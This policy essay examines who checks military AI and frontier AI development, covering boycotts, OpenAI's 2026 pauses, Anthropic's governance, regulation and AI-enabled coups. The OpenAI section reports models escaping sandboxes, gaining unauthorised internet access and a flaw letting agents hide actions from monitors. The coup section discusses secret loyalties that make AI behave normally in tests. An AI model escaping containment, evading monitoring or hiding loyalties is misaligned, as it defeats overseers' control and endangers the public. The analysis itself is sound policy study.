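A boycott by AI researchers got a quicker result at KAIST, a leading South Korean university of science and technology. In February 2018 KAIST opened a research centre for military AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. In April more than 50 researchers from about 30 countries, organised by the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh, said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He did so within days, and they ended the boycott.

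KAIST's president said the university had never intended to develop such weapons. If so, the boycott led to a public promise but did not stop any weapons work. The centre stayed open, no outsider inspected its work, and Hanwha could hire engineers elsewhere. The researchers had influence because a university depends on exchanges with foreign academics, whose goodwill matters much less to an arms manufacturer.

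In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics in the United States and Unitree in China, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also said they would try to find out what customers intended to do with the robots. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves.

Nobody has shown that any of the six signatories has since mounted a weapon on a robot, but their customers have not felt bound by the pledge. In 2023 US Marines fired a rocket launcher from a robot dog that observers identified as a Unitree model. The armed robots that Chinese soldiers brought to Cambodia in 2024 also looked like Unitree's, although Unitree said that it does not sell to the Chinese army. An ordinary buyer can resell a robot that costs a few thousand dollars, so a manufacturer can rarely control where it ends up. Ghost Robotics,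 which makes robot dogs for armed forces, did not sign the pledge.

### When engineers refuse

Engineers may object even when their employer doesn't. Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in both of its cases, although their employers were competing for the same military customers. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, but OpenAI kept the agreement.

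The substitution test applies to an engineer's refusal too. In autumn 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. Far fewer objected to work on military logistics. If there were 10,000 such researchers and 58% refused to work on these weapons, the remaining 4,200 would still far exceed the perhaps a dozen needed to build a targeting model for a small drone.

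The survey may also overstate opposition, because only about one in six of the researchers contacted replied, and people with strong views are often more likely to answer. In 2020 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a smaller survey of 160 AI professionals in American industry. More than three-quarters felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon projects. The two results are compatible, because a person can be willing to help an army predict when its trucks will break down but unwilling to build a weapon that selects its own targets.

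Refusal is more powerful inside a frontier laboratory, where a few hundred people may know how to train the best model and a rival would need months to replace them. Google's managers gave way in 2018 partly because they feared losing such people. But employees lose this influence once they finish the model. The company then needs far fewer staff to license it to an army, and engineers who resign can't take its parameters back.

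### Have norms changed anyone's behaviour?

Ipsos surveyed about 19,000 adults in 28 countries in late 2020 and early 2021 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It found that 61% opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war and 21% supported it. The most common objection was that machines should not be allowed to kill.

This opposition depends on what people think the alternative is. In survey experiments that Michael Horowitz published in 2016, American adults were less opposed to autonomous weapons when he told them the weapons would be more effective than the alternatives and would protect American troops. Governments are likely to make this case in a war. The international poll is also several years old, and people in Ukraine or Poland might answer differently now.

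The norm has influenced some companies. Google gave up a contract and stayed out of weapons work for several years, and Anthropic accepted large losses to keep its two limits. The norm may have influenced the Pentagon as well. In 2020, after the protests over Maven, the department adopted ethical principles for AI, partly to help it recruit engineers and work with technology companies. But a later secretary could easily dismiss those principles, and Hegseth's January 2026 memo has a section titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

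There is little evidence that the norm has stopped a state from building an autonomous weapon. Ukraine requires a person to make the final decision to strike, which may reflect a belief that machines should not decide to kill, but may equally reflect that the software is unreliable. Russia, which apparently uses such weapons already, has faced no obvious backlash at home or from its suppliers.

When the companies that share a norm against building dangerous AI or robotic weapons drop out, the remaining supplier gets the contract, along with the money and battlefield data to improve its product. The refusals may even make that supplier more dangerous, since the engineers who worried most about safety are no longer involved.

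A joint refusal would be much more effective for frontier AI than for drones, because frontier AI has few suppliers. If every frontier developer insisted on Anthropic's two limits, the Pentagon could not switch to a rival. It would have to change the law, try to force a company to sell, or use slightly weaker open-weight models. But the few executives who could agree on these limits could also agree on others, and neither voters nor soldiers would have a say in them.

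## When few can build the most capable AI, who checks their decisions?

Only a few companies can train a frontier model. This limits unilateral risk but raises concentration risk, because each company has few rivals with strong enough models to resist it.

Having few developers doesn't make any of them careful. Barnett and Scher rate the risk that people lose control of AI as equally high whether private companies compete or the US government runs a single national project. They also think a single project would make war more likely. With few developers, much depends on who can stop each one, and some decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 suggest who can.

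### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models twice in 2026. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the first pause came in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. The company paused again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

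On 28 September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which is useful, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* likewise describes this as the company's own choice.

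OpenAI's September pause in frontier model training lasted 11 days. Before ending it, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while evading its monitors. It resumed training on 1 October.

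The public learned on 23 October that OpenAI had resumed frontier AI training, too late for outsiders to object beforehand. A day earlier, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified this. The reviewers could examine and criticise OpenAI's systems, but the company didn't need their consent to resume training.

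Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in 2025, a safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt a release. It could have blocked GPT-6.1 Astra if managers had wanted to release it. There is no public sign that the committee had to do so, or that managers needed its approval to resume training.

A board's formal power may also fail when it is most needed. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The employees were a stronger check than the board, though in this case they used their power to restore the chief executive.

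The pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes hold back even when this puts it at a disadvantage. They are weaker evidence that it would hold back for long. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four months, so OpenAI lost little of its lead by pausing for eleven days.

### Anthropic's pledge and its trust

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It reasoned that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones determine how fast AI advances.

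Suppose four developers each have a 10% chance of building a model that causes a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If one developer permanently pauses and the others don't change, the chance falls to about 27%. The pause would increase the overall risk only if it raised each remaining developer's chance from 10% to above 13%. That could happen if the careful company's safety research helps its rivals, or if its customers move to a reckless developer and pay for its next model. But every developer can argue that its own pause would make the others more dangerous, and if they all accept that argument, none of them pauses.

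Before the change, under the policy's rules, the chief executive and another senior manager proposed amendments, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic created this trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to help balance its commercial interests with its public purpose. Being consulted gave the trust less power than a veto would have, but the trust also has some power over who sits on the board.

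In the autumn of 2026, that power was weaker in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes a board with seven seats in early October. The trust elected the directors for four of them, but one of those four was vacant, which left three directors elected by the trust and three others. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust lacked a working majority only because it had not filled the vacant seat.

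Anthropic changed the arrangement when it sold shares to the public in November. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes two special shares that carry no right to profits. The trust holds one, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public shareholders have at most 49.9% of those votes, however many shares they buy.

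Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. In October, four people held seats on the five-seat trust: Neil Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. According to loops, trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors.

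The trust's majority depends on a director it can't choose alone. It elects three directors, and other shareholders, including the founders, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee must consent to that person's appointment or removal. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten news agency report, describes this consent rule and predicts that the founders will control the committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Dario's sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on it. If the trust and the founders disagreed about a dangerous model, a director acceptable to both would cast the deciding vote.

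NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that Anthropic's trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to act through directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. He also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

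Slowing down costs more now that investors own shares. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly" (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Delaware law requires Anthropic to balance profit against its public purpose, but experts said the company has wide leeway to judge its own success.

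Anthropic's trust is more independent of the chief executive than a typical board, because the trustees own no shares and he doesn't appoint them. But the company doesn't need their approval to start a training run or release a model. They can change who makes later decisions, which may be too late if an earlier decision can't be reversed.

### What laws and accords add

The European Union's AI Act gives officials the strongest powers over frontier developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a *systemic risk* if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict the model or withdraw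 it from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission is independent of the companies and can intervene, but developers do not need its approval before putting a model on the market. The act also largely exempts research and development before that point, so it would have given the Commission little say over the training that OpenAI stopped and restarted.

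The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that sells a general model to both businesses and an army still has duties for the commercial model, but the act doesn't cover a system built solely for the army. The exemption therefore applies where a government has the most to gain from a dangerous capability and the public usually knows least.

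New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mainly requires disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish their plans for handling severe risks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, although each developer would have made the first judgement about its own model. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version without that ban.

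Illinois' SB 315 adds audits, which can show whether a company did what its published plan promised. But an audit becomes independent approval only if the company needs a favourable result before it can proceed, and SB 315 doesn't seem to require one. The auditor's independence also depends on who chooses and pays them. A developer that can change auditors every year will replace a strict one with a lenient one.

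The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers similar ground but is not legally binding. Executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the one-page text with President Trump. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes several layers of checks. Companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and try to prevent the models from hacking. A separate internal team checks that these measures work, and outsiders then review them. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that company boards also help with oversight.

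| Measure | Limits who may build | Adds independent approval | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | No, but officials can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | Safety duties, inspection and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Disclosure |
| Illinois' SB 315 | No | Apparently not | Audits |
| White House accord | No | No, since a company can ignore its reviewers | Voluntary controls and reviews |

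On 4 October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its other members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic. They report to the president and his chief of staff. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gives the group a role in enforcing the accord. Crowell & Moring expects the group to deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, although some industry leaders asked for it.

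In June, Trump ordered a scheme for officials to examine frontier models before public release, but companies can decline to take part. The scheme could become a form of independent approval if Congress made participation compulsory and gave the examiners job security.

### When soldiers can no longer refuse

Soldiers can check their government's power by disobeying orders, but a government that acquires both frontier AI and autonomous weapons may escape this check.

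*Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that soldiers' compassion is a check on rulers. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on their own people has to worry that they will change sides. Robots feel no compassion, so a dictator could use them for repression without that fear.

The more people a ruler needs to carry out an order, the more likely it is that someone will refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had seized power wanted to storm the Russian parliament, but the KGB's elite Alpha Group declined, and the coup collapsed within days. If an order needs twenty commanders to obey and each independently refuses 10% of the time, all twenty obey only about 12% of the time. If one officer can send the same order to twenty groups of autonomous weapons, the ruler needs only that officer to obey, which at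 the same refusal rate happens 90% of the time.

However, rulers rarely need everyone to obey. Refusal works as a check when it spreads faster than the ruler can find replacements. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the government replaced him and sent in other units, and soldiers killed hundreds of people or more.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extended the argument from weapons to AI in general in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in 2025. A coup normally needs soldiers, officials, engineers and planners, and AI could eventually do the work of all of them. They identify three ways in which this could help a small group seize power:

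- A head of state or chief executive openly makes AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law or the institution.
- Someone inserts a *secret loyalty*, so that a system behaves normally in tests but later serves that person. If AI systems help to design their successors, the loyalty could spread to models its creator never touched.
- A few people get exclusive access to much stronger AI than anyone else has, and use it to plan, hack or develop weapons.

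The last of these is the clearest case of concentration risk. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share powerful capabilities with several institutions, let outsiders test models for secret loyalties, and train models to refuse to help with a coup. They also recommend that armies buy AI from more than one supplier, so that AI with the same secret loyalty can't control every weapon.

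Their scenario depends on AI that can replace people across a whole state, which today's AI can't do. People still have to build, repair, charge and move the drones that Russia and Ukraine use. Those workers could refuse too, although a mechanic in a depot doesn't see a crowd of unarmed people and may not know where the drone will go.

Human soldiers also overthrow elected governments, as the Chilean army did in 1973, and autonomous forces could protect an elected leader from disloyal generals. People opposed to a ruler can also build cheap drones themselves, which makes repression harder. Both objections are reasonable, but the first depends on the leader being the one worth protecting, and the second depends on opponents getting enough weapons to matter against a state with factories.

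Engineers could also build weapons that refuse illegal orders. A well-designed weapon might do so more reliably than a conscript, who can be bribed or fear for his family. But whoever controls the software updates can remove that ability, and governments have reasons to want it removed. In the Anthropic case, judges on the D.C. Circuit treated a model's tendency to refuse military users as a danger to operations. Commanders face the same uncertainty with soldiers, who may refuse orders on grounds of conscience, but armies have had to accept it.

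Requiring independent approval could replace part of the lost check. If several people with separate keys had to consent before autonomous forces could operate inside the country, a ruler would again need more than one person to obey, though three key holders would still be easier to replace than twenty commanders.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The arguments about coups favour spreading power, but Bostrom made the best-known case for more central control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are beneficial or have mixed effects. A black ball, which nobody has drawn so far, is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

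His example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Most people would never do it. But if one person in a million wanted mass destruction, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people, and only a few would have to act.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make such devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from committing serious crimes, no global body can reliably make states cooperate, and people have widely varying motives. Bostrom's remedies include far stronger preventive policing and effective global governance. In an extreme version of such policing, everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, and officials would intervene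 when software detected suspicious activity.

Bostrom presents the hypothesis as one reason in favour of such powers, but he does not say that governments should build this system now, and he accepts that the powers could enable tyranny. Others think he gives that danger too little weight. The economist Bryan Caplan had already argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government would be especially dangerous, because totalitarian states have faced pressure from freer rivals and a global one would have none. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in *Democratising Risk* (2021), criticise the study of existential risk for relying on the values of a small group, and want more people to have a democratic say in how to respond to it.

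A global authority would avoid the unilateralist's curse, but nobody could correct it if it misjudged a technology. Its officials would need an outside check as much as any company does, but by design, no outside body would have comparable power.

How far the hypothesis applies to AI depends on what people need to build it. As long as training a frontier model takes a large data centre, inspectors need to check only those data centres. Barnett and Scher's preferred plan, an "off switch" that lets governments jointly halt dangerous development, relies on training being this concentrated. They rate the plan's risk of lasting bad government as medium, compared with high for an American national project. If a dangerous model could run on home computers, inspecting data centres would no longer be enough, and governments would have to choose between much more intrusive monitoring and accepting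 the risk.

### When would rivals agree to stop?

States might restrain themselves without a global authority if each would rather pause than race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each decide once whether to race towards AI far more capable than people or to pause. Without a catastrophe, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state loses C.

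If a state races and wins, it avoids catastrophe with probability s, which the paper sets at 0.85. If it pauses and wins, there is no catastrophe. Racing against a rival that pauses improves a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on B = (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build such AI.

Let L be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state should pause too when

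C ≥ W(1 − e⁻ᴮ)L/(1 − s) − 1.

If its rival races, the state should still pause when

C ≥ sW(eᴮ − 1)L/(1 − s) − 1.

The table lists the smallest C that satisfies each condition in a few cases, calculated from these formulas. Except where noted, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1.

| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| One of two equal rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
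| Equal rivals, smaller prize (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal rivals, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | Always | 1.4 |
| That leader's rival | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If two equal rivals both think a catastrophe would be five times as bad as a safe win would be good, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and otherwise race. If they think it would be ten times as bad, each will pause whatever the other does. If one is clearly ahead and they think a catastrophe would be 2.5 times as bad, the leader will pause but its rival will race in the hope of overtaking it.

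When there is a gap between the rivals, the weaker state therefore needs a greater fear of catastrophe before it will join a pause, but once it has that fear, neither state has to trust the other. Chip controls that hold back one rival could widen this gap and make that rival less willing to pause, even while they reduce its ability to race.

The model may make pausing look better than it is. One of the two states always gets the technology, even if both pause, so a "pause" means developing it slowly and with perfect safety. A real moratorium might leave both states without the technology, and slow development might still go wrong. The 15% risk comes from loosely related surveys of researchers, more than a third of whom saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of the seven people who wrote it work at the Future of Life Institute,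 which campaigns for a prohibition.

The paper also argues that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries set up from 2023. The American government's recent preference for voluntary accords suggests otherwise. In the model, the outcome depends on how leaders see the danger, which an election or a frightening accident could quickly change.

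According to the paper, a pause would probably be harder to agree on if more states could build the most capable AI. Two or three governments can negotiate and watch each other more easily than twenty, which is a reason to keep the number small regardless of the average builder's judgement. But the model treats each state as a single player, so it can show that a pause would serve a state's interests without showing that its president will choose one.

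### One builder, many builders or a few with outside approval

Governments have three broad options for frontier development: leave many builders unchecked, license a single builder, or allow a few builders and require each to get outside approval before it trains or releases a dangerous model. These options can be roughly compared using the model of the unilateralist's curse. As before, each judge has a 15.9% chance of wrongly favouring a harmful project and an 84.1% chance of correctly favouring a good one.

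| Design | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead | Who could decide for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty unchecked builders | 97% | Over 99.9% | Probably nobody |
| One licensed builder, which decides alone | 16% | 84% | The builder, or whoever controls the licence |
| Four builders, each with an independent approver | 10% | 99% | Nobody, unless several of them combine |

Four builders with approvers do better than the lone builder on both counts, but only if the approvers are independent. If each approver's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the builder's, the chance of the harmful project rises from 10% to about 23%, which is worse than with one builder. If the approvers sign whatever they receive, the chance is 50%. A government that can't create independent approvers would reduce accidents more by allowing fewer builders, but this would increase concentration.

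Deliberate abuse needs a separate calculation. Suppose that each builder has a 5% chance of having a leader who would try to use its AI to seize power. If there is only one builder, nobody else has comparable AI with which to resist, so suppose that half of such attempts would succeed. The risk is then 2.5%. With four builders there are more potential plotters, but rivals and approvers can expose or resist each one. If only one attempt in twenty succeeds, the risk is about 1%. Four builders are safer than one if fewer than about one attempt in eight succeeds. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that extra builders reduce the risk of a coup only if they would resist one another.

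The few companies able to build the most capable AI might not check one another's decisions. Four companies with the same government customer, the same investors and executives who meet regularly could act together. Requiring a licence to build such AI can make this worse, because licence holders share an interest in keeping others out and staying on good terms with the officials who grant licences.

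An approver in the third design would need to review a model before the developer trains or releases it, and have the staff to test it without relying on the developer's results. The approver would also need to be independent of the company and of any president who wants the model. METR and Redwood Research had some access but no power to refuse approval. Anthropic's trustees have protection from the chief executive, but the company doesn't need their consent to train or release a particular model. The European Commission can order a model off the EU market, but only after the developer has released it there.

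An American approver would have no power over a Chinese developer. The American and Chinese governments could each accept an approver the other trusts, at least for the largest training runs. But developers would then have to show a rival government's appointee much of what makes their models valuable.
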